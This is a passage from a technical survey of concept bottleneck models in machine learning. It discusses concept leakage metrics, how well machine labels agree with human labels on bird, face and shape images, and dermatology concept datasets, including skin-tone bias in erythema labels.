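They measured how much more information a predicted concept gives about the class than its true value does, using the same formula as Alshami and colleagues. For example, early in training, the values of "athletic performance" differed between articles on food, music and technology, although the concept should not distinguish those subjects. A second measure makes the same comparison for pairs of concepts.

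Their own model, f-CBM, adds an estimate of leakage to the training loss. It also replaces each weight in the final layer with a learned curve, so that a concept's contribution can level off at high values. With a fixed weight, the only way to get this effect is to distort the concept value itself. The comparison on the news task included an adapted version of Label-free CBM:

| Model | Articles correct | Leakage about the class | Leakage between concepts |
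|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM, adapted | 98.1% | 0.388 | 0.130 |
| Independent training | 97.3% | 0.027 | 0.004 |
| f-CBM | 97.7% | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The adapted version probably leaks more than the original would, because Moreau and colleagues trained its concept values and final layer together, whereas Oikarinen and colleagues fixed the concept values before training the final layer. The adapted version also had by far the largest errors in its concept values, but this comparison is unfair because the errors depend on the scale of the values and its training objective does not. The objective standardises the values first, so it rewards only the right pattern across examples.

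A more practical test is to intervene by replacing predicted concept values with the true ones. When Moreau and colleagues did this, f-CBM's accuracy rose steadily as they corrected more concepts, while the adapted Label-free CBM hardly improved. CT-CBM, which uses a residual during training, became less accurate, which suggests that the corrections erased leaked information that its final layer relied on.

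However, the "true" values in the news task are similarity scores from CLIP and the sentence model. If CLIP gave high scores for "hooked beak" to any green bird, a bottleneck that reproduced those scores exactly would have no concept error and no leakage by these measures, even though "hooked beak" would be the wrong name for the concept.

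## Expert labels and machine labels for the same concepts

To find out whether a machine uses "hooked beak" as people do, researchers have to compare its labels with human labels for the same concept on the same images. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison. Every system received the list of concepts that people had already labelled, so no system could gain or lose from its choice of concepts. The fixed list also excluded irrelevant phrases such as "a Mohs hardness of 10" and "a trackpad or mouse", which language models had written for earlier concept bottleneck models for classifying birds.

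### Data sets, annotators and models

The comparison uses three collections of images:

- Shapes3d contains computer-generated pictures of an object in a room. Its 42 concepts are the possible colours of the floor, wall and object, and the object's size and shape. The task is to say whether the picture shows a red pill.
- CelebA contains photographs of celebrities. The task is to predict the recorded gender from 39 other attributes, such as glasses or a smile.
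- CUB is the bird collection, with 112 attributes and 200 species. Debole and colleagues describe its labels as sufficient for inferring the species, so they must be the voted labels, because the crowdworkers' own marks are not.

Debole and colleagues loosely call the human labels "expert annotations". Crowdworkers labelled the birds, and the Shapes3d labels are exact because they describe how each picture was generated.

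Three models labelled the concepts: CLIP, Grounding DINO and a small version of LLaVA, which answers questions about images and here output "yes" or "no" for each concept. Debole and colleagues trained Label-free CBM and LaBo with CLIP's scores, VLG-CBM with Grounding DINO's labels, and a simple bottleneck with LLaVA's answers. They trained a fifth model, an ordinary bottleneck, on the human labels.

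The models also differ in ways unrelated to their labels. On Shapes3d and CelebA, for example, the systems based on CLIP and Grounding DINO use CLIP's image encoder, while the models trained on human labels and on LLaVA's answers both use the same smaller, standard network. The fairest comparison is therefore between the latter two models.

### How often the annotators agree with people

Debole and colleagues first compared the labels themselves. Precision is the share of an annotator's "yes" labels that are also "yes" in the human labels, and recall is the share of the human "yes" labels that the annotator found. These are the averages over all concepts, with precision before the slash:

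| Annotator | Shapes3d | CelebA | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

Each Shapes3d picture has one floor colour, one wall colour, one object colour, one size and one shape, so 5 of the 42 concepts are present. Random "yes" labels would be right 12% of the time, and LLaVA's "yes" labels were right no more often. The models must have seen plenty of colours and simple shapes in training, so Debole and colleagues suspect that the problem is the artificial images, which are too unlike the training data. Schmalwasser and colleagues gave the same explanation for Grounding DINO's failure on geometric shapes.

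Some of the disagreement on CelebA may come from the choice of attributes rather than from annotator error, because people also disagree about attributes such as "attractive", "big nose" and "young".

CLIP's figures somewhat overstate how well it would do for a user who has no human labels. Its scores are decimals, so Debole and colleagues had to choose a cut-off for each concept, and they fitted the cut-offs to human labels from part of the test set.

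### Annotators that know the class

LLaVA had a different advantage, because it was given the class of the image before being asked whether the image contained the concept. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) printed this prompt in the preprint of the same title. For a bird, LLaVA could therefore answer from what it had learned about the species, without finding the attribute in the photograph. This would raise its agreement with the voted labels in particular, because they are the same for every bird of a species.

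Grounding DINO may have had a further advantage. In VLG-CBM, Srivastava and colleagues had it search each image only for the concepts of that image's class, and Debole and colleagues do not report whether they kept this step. If they did, and took each species' concepts from the voted labels, the detector could hardly have produced a false positive on the birds, because every concept it searched for would have been correct by definition.

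The bird figures suggest that something of this kind happened. In the comparison by Saralajew and colleagues, crowdworkers marked an attribute as present when the voted label was "no" in about 12% of photograph-concept pairs. Only about 10% of voted labels are "yes", so the workers' marks would have a precision of about a half at best. The voted labels also describe parts that the photograph hides. Grounding DINO matched these labels with a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.90, which is unlikely for a detector that relied only on the photograph. Separate lists for each class would give away much less on Shapes3d and CelebA, which have only two classes, and Grounding DINO's precision on them was 0.18 and 0.56 respectively.

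Another possible explanation for the high agreement on birds is that bird photographs resemble the detector's training data more than the other images do. The high agreement is weak evidence that machines can recognise fine attributes. A user who wants labels for new photographs of unknown species should expect lower agreement.

### Measuring leakage, disentanglement and impurity

Debole and colleagues then examined the concepts that the five bottlenecks had learned. Their leakage measure, LEAK, tests whether predicted concept values reveal more about the class than the true labels do. They sort the concepts by how strongly the true labels correlate with the class, weakest first. For the first $\ell$ concepts, they train one linear classifier on the predicted values and another on the true labels, and compare their F1 scores:

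$$\text{gap}_\ell = F_1^{\text{predicted}}(\ell) - F_1^{\text{true}}(\ell).$$

They repeat this for every $\ell$ up to the number of concepts $k$ and average the gaps, counting negative ones as zero:

$$\text{LEAK} = \frac{1}{kZ}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\max(\text{gap}_\ell, 0), \qquad Z = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}F_1^{\text{true}}(\ell).$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes the highest possible score 1. Suppose there are three concepts, and the classifiers score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 with predicted values and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 with true labels. The gaps are 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1, and the negative gap counts as 0. The scores with true labels average 0.5, so LEAK is $(0.3 + 0.2 + 0)/(3 \times 0.5)$, or about 0.33.

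In a test on artificial data, the leakage measure was 0.02 for random concept values and 0.001 for noisy copies of the true values. It was up to 0.96 for values that contained the class and about 0.6 for values that mixed the concepts together, so it detects leakage. But Debole and colleagues warn that a model that predicts the class badly will tend to score low, because its concept values rarely predict the class better than the true concept labels do.

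Disentanglement measures whether each variable carries information about only one concept. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, learns to predict the true concepts from the model's values. $P_{ij}$ is the share of variable $i$'s usefulness that goes to predicting concept $j$, and the variable's score is

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} P_{ij}\log_k P_{ij}.$$

With four concepts, a "hooked beak" variable scores 1 if it helps to predict only hooked beaks, 0.5 if it is equally useful for predicting hooked beaks and green plumage but no other concept, and 0 if it is equally useful for predicting all four. The model's disentanglement is the weighted average of its variables' scores.

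This measure penalises a model even when the concepts really do occur together, as hooked beaks and green plumage do in parrots. The oracle impurity score allows for that. It trains a second random forest to predict the true concepts from each other and compares the two tables of usefulness:

$$\text{OIS} = \frac{2}{k}\sum_{i,j=1}^{k}\left(R_{ij} - R^{\text{true}}_{ij}\right)^2.$$

$R_{ij}$ measures how well the model's variable $i$ predicts concept $j$, and $R^{\text{true}}_{ij}$ measures how well the true label of concept $i$ predicts concept $j$. A score of 0 means the predicted concepts are related to each other exactly as the true ones are.

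### Accurate answers from inaccurate concepts

These are the averages over five training runs. Higher is better for task F1, the concept score and disentanglement, and lower is better for LEAK and impurity:

| Images | Model and source of labels | Task F1 | Concept score | LEAK | Disentanglement | Impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | Ordinary bottleneck, human | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
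| | Simple bottleneck, LLaVA | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| | LaBo, CLIP | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| | Label-free CBM, CLIP | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| | VLG-CBM, Grounding DINO | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| CelebA | Ordinary bottleneck, human | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| | Simple bottleneck, LLaVA | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| | LaBo, CLIP | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
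| | Label-free CBM, CLIP | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| | VLG-CBM, Grounding DINO | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Birds | Ordinary bottleneck, human | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| | Simple bottleneck, LLaVA | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| | LaBo, CLIP | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| | Label-free CBM, CLIP | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| | VLG-CBM, Grounding DINO | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

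On Shapes3d, Label-free CBM recognises the red pill almost as well as the model trained on human labels, although its concepts are far less accurate. Its "green object" variable also responds to lime objects and to green and lime floors and walls. A user could therefore read a high value as "the object is green" when the image shows a red object in front of a green wall.

The two models with the same network show how much the labels matter. When LLaVA's answers replaced the human labels, the concept score fell from 0.99 to 0.17 on Shapes3d, from 0.75 to 0.51 on CelebA and from 0.91 to 0.43 on the birds. The task score fell sharply only on Shapes3d. It did not change on CelebA and fell by 3 points on the birds. On those two datasets, a developer who checked only whether the predictions were right would not have noticed the drop in concept score.

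Human labels gave the best concept score, disentanglement and impurity on all three collections. Over 75 training runs, the concept score had a rank correlation of 0.86 with disentanglement and −0.76 with impurity, so the agreement between the three measures is weaker evidence than it seems. The smallest gap between VLG-CBM and the human-labelled model was on the birds, where VLG-CBM's annotator may have had information about which attributes belonged to each species.

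The fixed vocabulary also lowered the species scores of the machine-labelled models. In their original versions, Label-free CBM used 370 concepts for the birds, VLG-CBM 723 and LaBo at least 2,000. Debole and colleagues suspect that the longer lists preserved more information about the species, which would fit the results of the experiments with random words. LaBo's score was especially low, at 0.27, probably because it was the only model without a network already trained on the birds.

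### The scale of the concept score

The concept scores are odd. Debole and colleagues define the score as the area under the ROC curve, averaged over the concepts. This is the AUC used elsewhere for concept predictions, and they mention no rescaling. On the usual scale, guessing gives 0.5, so a score of 0.31 would mean that the "cube" values tend to be higher for pictures without a cube. Reversing the sign of every value would then raise the score to 0.69.

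The other results make it unlikely that the bird scores are ordinary AUCs. If they were, reversing the signs would raise Label-free CBM's score from 0.25 to 0.75 and LLaVA's only from 0.43 to 0.57, so Label-free CBM's variables would contain more information about their concepts. A random forest can use a variable whichever way its sign points, so we would expect Label-free CBM to be better disentangled. Its disentanglement is lower, at 0.19 against LLaVA's 0.27. Scores from text can also be much higher than 0.31 on the usual scale. *Text2Concept* (Moayeri, 2023) reached an AUC of 0.8 for the attributes of another collection of photographs, using concept vectors computed from text.

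Two other scales would fit the numbers better. If the published score is twice the AUC minus 1, guessing scores 0, and 0.31 corresponds to an ordinary AUC of about 0.66. If it is the area under the precision-recall curve, guessing scores roughly the share of images that show the concept, which averages 0.12 on Shapes3d. Either way, 0.31 would be better than chance but poor. The scores can rank models on the same images, but we can't say how far above chance each one is without knowing the scale.

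### Human labels do not prevent leakage

The leakage results are less favourable to human labels. On CelebA, the human-labelled model had a LEAK score of 0.41, about the same as LaBo's 0.42. The 39 attributes do not determine the recorded gender, so a model can gain accuracy from leakage. In the human-labelled model, most of the leakage came from a few concepts, especially "big lips" and "bald", while in LaBo each concept leaked a little.

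The two highest CelebA scores, 0.99 with LLaVA and 0.92 with Grounding DINO, came from the models whose annotators were given the class or may have been. The other three models scored between 0.41 and 0.53. If the prompt identified the person in a photograph as a man, that could have influenced LLaVA's answers about moustaches, lipstick and earrings. A bottleneck trained on those answers would then learn to include gender in all of these variables. Debole and colleagues do not test this explanation, but they could by removing the class from the prompt and relabelling the images.

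On the bird data, the human-labelled model leaked more (0.10) than all four machine-labelled ones (0.01 to 0.02). This is weak evidence for machine labels, because the voted labels already identify nearly every species. It is hard for any model's concept values to identify species better than those labels do, and inaccurate concepts are the least likely to. Bird models that predicted species better also leaked more (rank correlation 0.97).

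The design of the bird model may also contribute. Its image network had already learned to name the species, and the concept layer takes that network's 200 outputs, one per species, as its input. The model therefore works out the attributes from something close to a species prediction, although its explanations suggest that it works out the species from the attributes. A few decimals calculated from species scores can separate many more species than the same number of yes-or-no labels. This fits Debole and colleagues' finding that the human-labelled model's gaps were largest when the classifiers had few concepts.

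They conclude that vision-language models are not yet an accurate substitute for good expert labels, but that leakage is a problem with both. The data support this for the annotators they tested. Human labels made the concept names considerably more accurate but did not stop the variables from carrying additional information.

### Would a stronger annotator do better?

All three annotators are small or old by the standards of 2026. Debole and colleagues accept that larger models might label better, but excluded them because of their cost and because bottleneck systems rarely used them. This is a serious limitation for Shapes3d in particular, because naming the colour of a wall is an easy task, and failure at it is better evidence about the annotator than about machine labels in general.

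Evidence from stronger models is mixed. GPT-4.1 agreed only moderately with the crowdworkers' bird attributes in the test by De Santis and colleagues. *Simulating Concept Bottlenecks with Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses large vision-language models to describe the visual concepts in an image, and a small classifier then predicts the class from the description. The vision-language models predicted the concepts accurately, but only after additional training, so the result does not show how well such models label concepts without it.

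The bird data cannot settle the question. An annotator that recognised the species and looked up its typical attributes would match the voted labels better than one that described each photograph perfectly, so a higher score could mean that the annotator's labels are less grounded in the photographs. A better test would use images that people had labelled individually and carefully, and an annotator that did not know the class.

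### Putting images in order of redness

Some of an annotator's faults can be found without human labels, because its answers contradict each other. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice et al., 2026) requires a model's concept to change in the same direction as a person's. If a person finds one apple redder than another, the model's value for "red" should also be higher for that apple, by any amount.

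The test used a series of copies of one handwritten-digit image, each with more red than the last. CLIP scored how well each copy matched the word "red". Two other vision-language models, Moondream2 and Qwen2, received the copies in pairs, labelled A and B, and had to pick the redder one. Each model compared each pair three times, and the majority answer counted.

The three models gave different answers in most cases and often got the order wrong. With Moondream2 and Qwen2, swapping the positions of two images could also change which one the model picked as redder. No consistent ranking can produce such answers, so at least some of them must be wrong.

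Barbiero and colleagues then corrected the ranking for Moondream2, which had made the most errors, without further training. They made a set of example images, sorted them by redness and recorded how Moondream2's image encoder represented them. They matched each test image to the example with the nearest representation and ranked the test images by the positions of their matches, which put them all in the correct order. The encoder therefore contained the information about redness, and the errors probably arose when the rest of the model turned that information into an answer.

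The experiment covers one concept and copies of one image, so it does not show how often such errors occur in practice. A model that is bad at comparing shades could also still be good at detecting whether something is red at all. The errors matter most for bottlenecks that use CLIP's decimal scores as concept values, because their predictions depend on small differences in those values.

The repair also requires some of the manual work that machine labels are meant to avoid. A computer can generate pictures in any shade of red, but to repair "hooked beak" someone would have to collect photographs of beaks and sort them by how hooked they are. The photographs would also have to differ in little else, and example sets for TCAV present the same difficulty.

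### Estimating the uncertainty of machine labels

An annotator's mistakes would do less harm if a bottleneck could separate reliable labels from unreliable ones. VLG-CBM attempts this crudely with a fixed confidence threshold, but the method doesn't show what error rate the threshold implies. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Li and Huai, 2026) chooses the threshold with conformal risk control, a statistical method that uses a separate set of images to guarantee that an average loss stays below a chosen limit.

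For each image, their system accepts the concepts whose confidence is at least $1 - \lambda$, so a larger $\lambda$ accepts more. It measures three losses on the accepted concepts:

- Discriminability loss is low if the accepted concepts are similar to the image, according to an image encoder and a text encoder, compared with the concepts of other classes.
- Coverage loss is low if every concept on the class's list has a similar phrase among the accepted ones.
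- Diversity loss is low if the accepted concepts differ from one another.

For each loss, Li and Huai calculate the average $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ over $N$ calibration images and find the smallest $\lambda$ for which

$$\hat{R}(\lambda) \le \alpha - \frac{1-\alpha}{N},$$

where $\alpha$ is the limit. With 400 images and a limit of 0.2, the average must be at most $0.2 - 0.8/400 = 0.198$. The small margin allows for chance differences between the calibration images and new ones. The system uses the largest of the three values of $\lambda$, so that all three limits hold. They prove that the expected losses on a new image then stay within the limits, provided that it comes from the same source as the calibration images.

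Strict filtering leaves some concepts with few examples, so Li and Huai paste image patches that reliably show a rare concept into other images of the same class. They avoid covering any concept that the system has already accepted in those images.

The guarantee is valid, but it does not limit the number of false labels. None of the three losses compares a label with what a person sees in the image, and all three fall or stay the same whenever the system accepts another concept, even if that concept is absent. If Grounding DINO wrongly finds a hooked beak on a parrot whose beak is hidden, accepting the label cannot make the limits harder to meet. The method finds the strictest threshold that still leaves each image with enough varied concepts. This is useful for building a bottleneck, but it does not measure how likely a label is to be wrong. The detector also searches only for the concepts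 of the image's own class, as in VLG-CBM.

The same statistical method could limit false labels if people labelled the calibration images. The loss would then be the share of concepts that the system accepted but people marked as absent, and the guarantee would apply to what "hooked beak" means to a person. People would need to label perhaps a few hundred images instead of the whole collection. Debole and colleagues similarly suggest using the machine annotator's confidence during training and asking people to label the concepts on which the annotator does worst.

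## Skin images: dermatologists' labels and an automatic annotator

Crowdworkers can label a few hundred images with little work, but medical images need specialists, such as the radiologists who graded the knee X-rays. Dermatology suits concept-based explanations because dermatologists already use an established vocabulary to describe what they see.

### A vocabulary with definitions

*SkinCon* (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first medical image set that specialists labelled in detail with concepts useful for many diseases. It contains 3,886 photographs of skin disease, labelled with 48 concepts. Of the photographs, 3,230 come from Fitzpatrick17k, a collection taken from two online atlases, and 656 come from Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), in which biopsies confirmed every diagnosis. Two dermatologists chose the concepts using a standard textbook, and one dermatologist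 with six years' experience labelled the images.

Many of the terms have exact definitions. A macule is flat and less than 1 cm across, and a patch is flat and larger. A plaque is raised and more than 1 cm across but less than 1 cm high, while a nodule is at least 1 cm high. However, the labeller has to judge these sizes from a photograph, and Daneshjou and colleagues expect this to cause some errors. Doctors would also normally check for induration, a hardening of the skin, by touch.

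Some concepts are also much more common than others. In the Fitzpatrick17k photographs, erythema (redness) appears 2,139 times and plaques 1,967 times, but ten of the 48 concepts appear ten times or fewer. "Burrow", the tunnel that a scabies mite digs, appears in five photographs. Daneshjou and colleagues found that the accuracy of linear concept classifiers levelled off at about 50 examples, so their explanations used only the 22 concepts with at least that many.

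Derm7pt is an older and narrower set of 1,011 images, labelled with seven criteria for melanoma. The criteria come from a checklist that doctors use on magnified images of a mole, and they don't cover other skin conditions such as eczema. An atypical pigment network, a blue-whitish veil and atypical blood vessels count two points each. Irregular streaks, irregular pigmentation, irregular dots and globules, and signs that part of the lesion has regressed count one each. A total of three or more suggests melanoma, so the checklist is in effect a concept bottleneck with fixed weights.

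SkinCon's vocabulary is much broader but still lacks some concepts, such as stretch marks and nail abnormalities, which are labelled in DermaCon-IN, a set from clinics in South India. In *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology*, Wermelinger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026) measured how well SkinCon's 48 concepts predict a diagnosis. They combined SkinCon, DermaCon-IN and two sets with expert captions into 20,411 records, using a language model to extract concepts from the captions. A classifier given only the concepts sorted the records into nine disease groups with an AUC of 0.856. One given features from a large image network reached 0.891. If we use these AUCs instead of accuracies in the completeness formula, the concepts score $(0.856-0.5)/(0.891-0.5)$, or about 0.91.

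That coverage is high for a coarse task. Wermelinger and colleagues could remove 18 concepts without a significant drop in AUC, or 8 without a significant drop in average precision. They warn against treating the removed concepts as unimportant. For example, "burrow" hardly matters for separating nine broad groups but matters a great deal for recognising scabies. More than half of the records got their concepts from captions, where a finding that the writer didn't mention counts as absent.

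### How far dermatologists agree

Daneshjou and colleagues checked their labels in two ways. A dermatologist reviewed 323 photographs with the concepts already marked and agreed with 1,056 of the 1,082 marks (97.6%). Because approving someone else's marks is easier than finding what they missed, two dermatologists then labelled 956 photographs independently. Their labels matched SkinCon's 94% of the time.

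This figure is compatible with a lot of disagreement about which findings are present, because the average photograph has only about three of the 48 concepts. If the percentage counts every concept on every photograph, someone who marked nothing would still agree with SkinCon about 94% of the time. Two dermatologists who each marked three concepts, with only one in common, would agree on 44 of the 48, or 92%.

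*When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues, 2026) examines 643 photographs that SkinCon labels as having no erythema (redness) and that also have captions checked by dermatologists. The captions for 188 of them (29%) mention redness. SkinCon's labels aren't necessarily all wrong in these cases, since some caption writers may have mentioned redness because they expected it with the disease.

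Annotators also disagree when they answer multiple-choice questions. For *DermaVQA-DAS* (2025), two dermatologists wrote a schema of 72 questions about patients' photographs, and three medical annotators answered some of them. In a sample of 21 cases, 88% of the detailed labels had a clear majority. The project uses the majority vote as the correct answer, which leaves the correct answers for the other 12% without firm support.

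### MONET: learning concepts from medical literature

MONET, short for "medical concept retriever", scores skin concepts without learning from concept labels. Researchers at the University of Washington and Stanford published it in *Nature Medicine* in 2024. In the Allen School's *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems* (2024), lead author Chanwoo Kim contrasted their approach with the usual pursuit of diagnostic performance.

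The training data are 105,550 pairs of images and texts from PubMed articles and textbooks, according to *Synthesized clinical notes enable training robust multimodal AI models*. MONET has an image encoder and a text encoder, like CLIP, and learns to match each image with its own text. In a batch of pairs, let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity of image $i$ and text $j$. Training of this kind reduces

$$-\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}},$$

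where $\tau$ controls how sharply the model distinguishes similar texts, and a matching term compares each text with all the images. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.3 to its own text and 0.1 to each of three others, and $\tau$ is 0.1. The fraction is then $e^3/(e^3 + 3e)$, or about 0.71, and training tries to bring it closer to 1.

MONET can then score any phrase against an image, as CLIP does, so labelling images for "burrow" takes no more work than labelling them for "erythema". But MONET can only learn a concept that appears often enough in the literature alongside pictures that show it.

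The developers' model card, *MONET (Medical cONcept rETriever)* on Hugging Face, describes its annotations as competitive with those of supervised models trained on concept-labelled clinical images. The results of an outside test were less encouraging. *Derm1M* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared MONET with DermLIP, a similar model that the same team trained on about ten times as many image-text pairs. On Derm7pt's criteria, MONET had an average AUC of 0.689 and DermLIP 0.688. On 32 SkinCon concepts, DermLIP led by 0.023, and MONET's AUC was about 0.75, based on the published averages. The Derm7pt result means that, given one image with a criterion and one without, MONET would rank them correctly about 69% of the time. That is useful for searching a large collection but a weak basis for explaining one patient's diagnosis.

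The concepts that such models find difficult are often not the rare ones. *Data Alignment for Zero-Shot Concept Generation in Dermatology AI* (2024) tested five versions of CLIP on SkinCon's concepts, without training them on the labels. These are the lowest and highest scores of the five versions, where guessing would give about 0.5:

| Concept | Fitzpatrick17k photographs | Scores |
|---|---|---|
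| Plaque | 1,967 | 0.57–0.66 |
| Scale (flaking skin) | 686 | 0.42–0.52 |
| Nodule | 189 | 0.72–0.77 |
| Ulcer | 154 | 0.82–0.89 |
| Telangiectasia (fine, visible blood vessels) | 100 | 0.37–0.57 |
| Abscess | 5 | 0.79–0.93 |

For scale, a classifier trained on SkinCon has 686 examples to learn from, while the CLIP models did little better than guessing. The CLIP models appear to do well on abscesses, for which SkinCon has only five examples, too few to train a reliable classifier or to test one. If the score is an AUC, moving a single abscess from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower it by 0.2. A machine annotator can supply labels for rare findings, but SkinCon has too few examples of them to check whether those labels are right.

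### Auditing with concept scores

*Toward trustworthy medical AI via leveraging foundation models* proposes three uses for MONET: auditing data, auditing models and building interpretable models. To audit a data set, a researcher can rank the images by their score for a concept such as "ruler" and check whether rulers appear more often next to malignant lesions. To audit a classifier, the researcher can look for concepts that are common in the images it misclassifies.

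Audits are less demanding than explanations because a person can inspect the highest-scoring images and discard false positives, but missed images are harder to notice. Yan, Hu and colleagues compared the ten highest-scoring images for rulers, nails, hair and pen markings, and found that MONET had trouble with subtle rulers and did worse than DermLIP on nails.

Some data sets also include machine scores. Wermelinger and colleagues point out that the concept probabilities in MILK10k, another collection of skin images, come from an image-text model trained on medical literature. A bottleneck trained on those probabilities would learn their systematic errors.

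### Expert words or discovered concepts

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DermFM-Zero*, compared an expert vocabulary with concepts that a sparse autoencoder had discovered. Their image-text model, DermFM-Zero, learned from more than four million images and image-text pairs. They named each discovered concept with the model's text encoder, as in Discover-then-Name, and trained linear classifiers to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 827 Derm7pt images. The classifiers had these AUCs:

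| Source of image features | All features, no concepts | Expert vocabulary | Discovered concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.819 | 0.757 | 0.707 |
| MONET | 0.760 | 0.811 | 0.765 |
| DermFM-Zero | 0.947 | 0.911 | 0.939 |

Discovered concepts did better than the expert vocabulary only with DermFM-Zero. Yan, Li and colleagues conclude that discovery needs a model whose features are already well organised and close to clinical knowledge. This is plausible, but a dictionary of discovered concepts usually has many more entries than an expert list, and the experiments with random words showed that a long list can preserve accuracy whatever its entries mean.

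There is better evidence that some of the concepts are real. When Yan, Li and colleagues searched for images with a pigment network, 94% of DermFM-Zero's top 50 results showed one, compared with 80% for MONET and 52% for CLIP. For streaks, the shares were 64%, 58% and 22%. They also switched off the five dictionary entries that responded most strongly to rulers, pen markings or hair, which raised the AUC on images with those artefacts by 12% to 38%.

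Without a specialised model, discovered concepts can have absurd names. De Santis and colleagues show an example in which a Discover-then-Name model built on general-purpose CLIP predicted melanoma, and the two concepts that contributed most were "magnesium" and "ted". In their VLG-CBM example, "cancer" contributed most to a melanoma prediction. "Cancer" is harder for a doctor to dismiss than "magnesium" because it looks like medical evidence, although it only restates part of the diagnosis.

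A small number of labels can also be enough to learn useful concepts. *Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) used 50 positive and 50 negative Derm7pt images to learn a vector for each of 12 checklist concepts, then applied the vectors to HAM10000, a collection of skin images in seven classes that has no concept labels. With one image network, a bottleneck based on the vectors had an F1 score of 74.0%. Eight unnamed concepts from the factorisation method ICE had 80.4%, about the same as the original network. Replacing the bottleneck's final layer with one that adds up the evidence for and against each diagnosis raised its score to 79.5%. The test set had only 140 images, so the remaining difference means little. With the labelled version, a doctor can see that irregular streaks count towards melanoma, while the ICE version displays "Feature 3" with some example images.

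Other studies using few labels found similar results. In *Towards Concept-based Interpretability of Skin Lesion Diagnosis using Vision-Language Models* (2023), general CLIP models matched MONET on a collection of skin images after training on 40 to 60 labelled images. *A Two-Step Concept-Based Approach for Enhanced Interpretability and Trust* (2024) uses one model to predict the concepts in an image and a language model to make a diagnosis from them. With one worked example in the prompt, this method reached a balanced accuracy of 85% on PH2, a set of 200 images. These results are for diagnosis, mostly of melanoma, and don't show whether a few dozen labels would be enough for a model to recognise a rare concept correctly.

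### Redness on dark skin

The bottleneck model that Daneshjou and colleagues built from SkinCon's labels predicted malignancy on DDI with an AUC of 0.643 for the lightest skin, 0.727 for intermediate skin and 0.542 for the darkest. The original classifier scored 0.649, 0.632 and 0.528. Both models were close to chance on the darkest skin. Derm7pt isn't useful here because it has no images of dark skin.

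The labels themselves also depend on skin tone. Li and colleagues compared how often SkinCon marks a concept on dark and light skin within the same disease, using the model

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha_d + \beta D,$$

where $P$ is the probability of a mark, $\alpha_d$ is a constant for disease $d$, and $D$ is 1 for dark skin and 0 for light skin. The odds ratio $e^\beta$ was 0.17 for erythema. If dermatologists marked erythema in 80% of the light-skinned cases of a disease, the odds would be 4 to 1. On dark skin they would fall to 0.68 to 1, which means a mark in only about 40% of cases. The odds ratios for darker and lighter patches were 6.2 and 4.5, while papules and scale, which don't depend on colour, showed no clear difference.

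Redness has less contrast on dark skin, so Li and colleagues think missed erythema is the most plausible explanation for the first result. The changes in pigment may be partly real, since inflammation more often leaves dark patches on darker skin. They tried to confirm the missed erythema with the captions, but had too few images, and the caption writers had seen the same photographs.

A concept model trained on these labels repeated the pattern on new images, with an odds ratio of 0.25 for erythema, although it wasn't given the patients' skin tone. Software for finding label errors didn't help. Li and colleagues tested three methods on the photographs where captions mention redness but SkinCon doesn't. The best had an AUC of 0.65, compared with 0.72 for a baseline that used only how often each disease is labelled with erythema. One method flags a label when a model trained without that image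 predicts a different one. It flagged "erythema present" three to four times as often on dark skin as on light skin, and "erythema absent" only about half as often. An auditor who acted on these flags would have deleted more erythema labels on dark skin, where they were probably already too rare.

Such an error is hard for a clinician to see in an explanation. If a bottleneck gives "erythema" a low value for inflamed dark skin, the explanation is causally faithful, but on dark skin the variable may mean something closer to "obviously red", so the name is less accurate for some patients than for others. A clinician who corrects concepts from the photograph may also miss the redness, while one who examines the patient is more likely to notice it. Yan, Li and colleagues tested DermFM-Zero's diagnoses with more than 1,100 clinicians, but they haven't yet tested how its concepts affect clinical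 decisions, or whether clinicians' use of the model is fair across skin tones.

Li and colleagues recommend that labelling guidelines describe erythema as it looks on dark skin, often violet or dusky, and that data sets report odds ratios by skin tone for every concept. The second recommendation is difficult to follow for rare findings because only 424 of SkinCon's Fitzpatrick17k photographs show dark skin. If concepts were equally common on all skin tones, one with 100 examples would have about 13 on dark skin, and "burrow" would probably have one or none.

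## A few labelled concepts and room for others

A dermatologist can label some findings in some images, but rarely every finding in every image. Researchers apply the word "hybrid" to three ways of working with such partial labels, which would look like this for the bird classifier:

- Labels for some concepts only: people label beak shape and wing colour in every photograph, and the model learns further variables that have no names.
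- Labels for some images only: people label every attribute in 500 photographs, and the model infers the attributes of the other 11,288.
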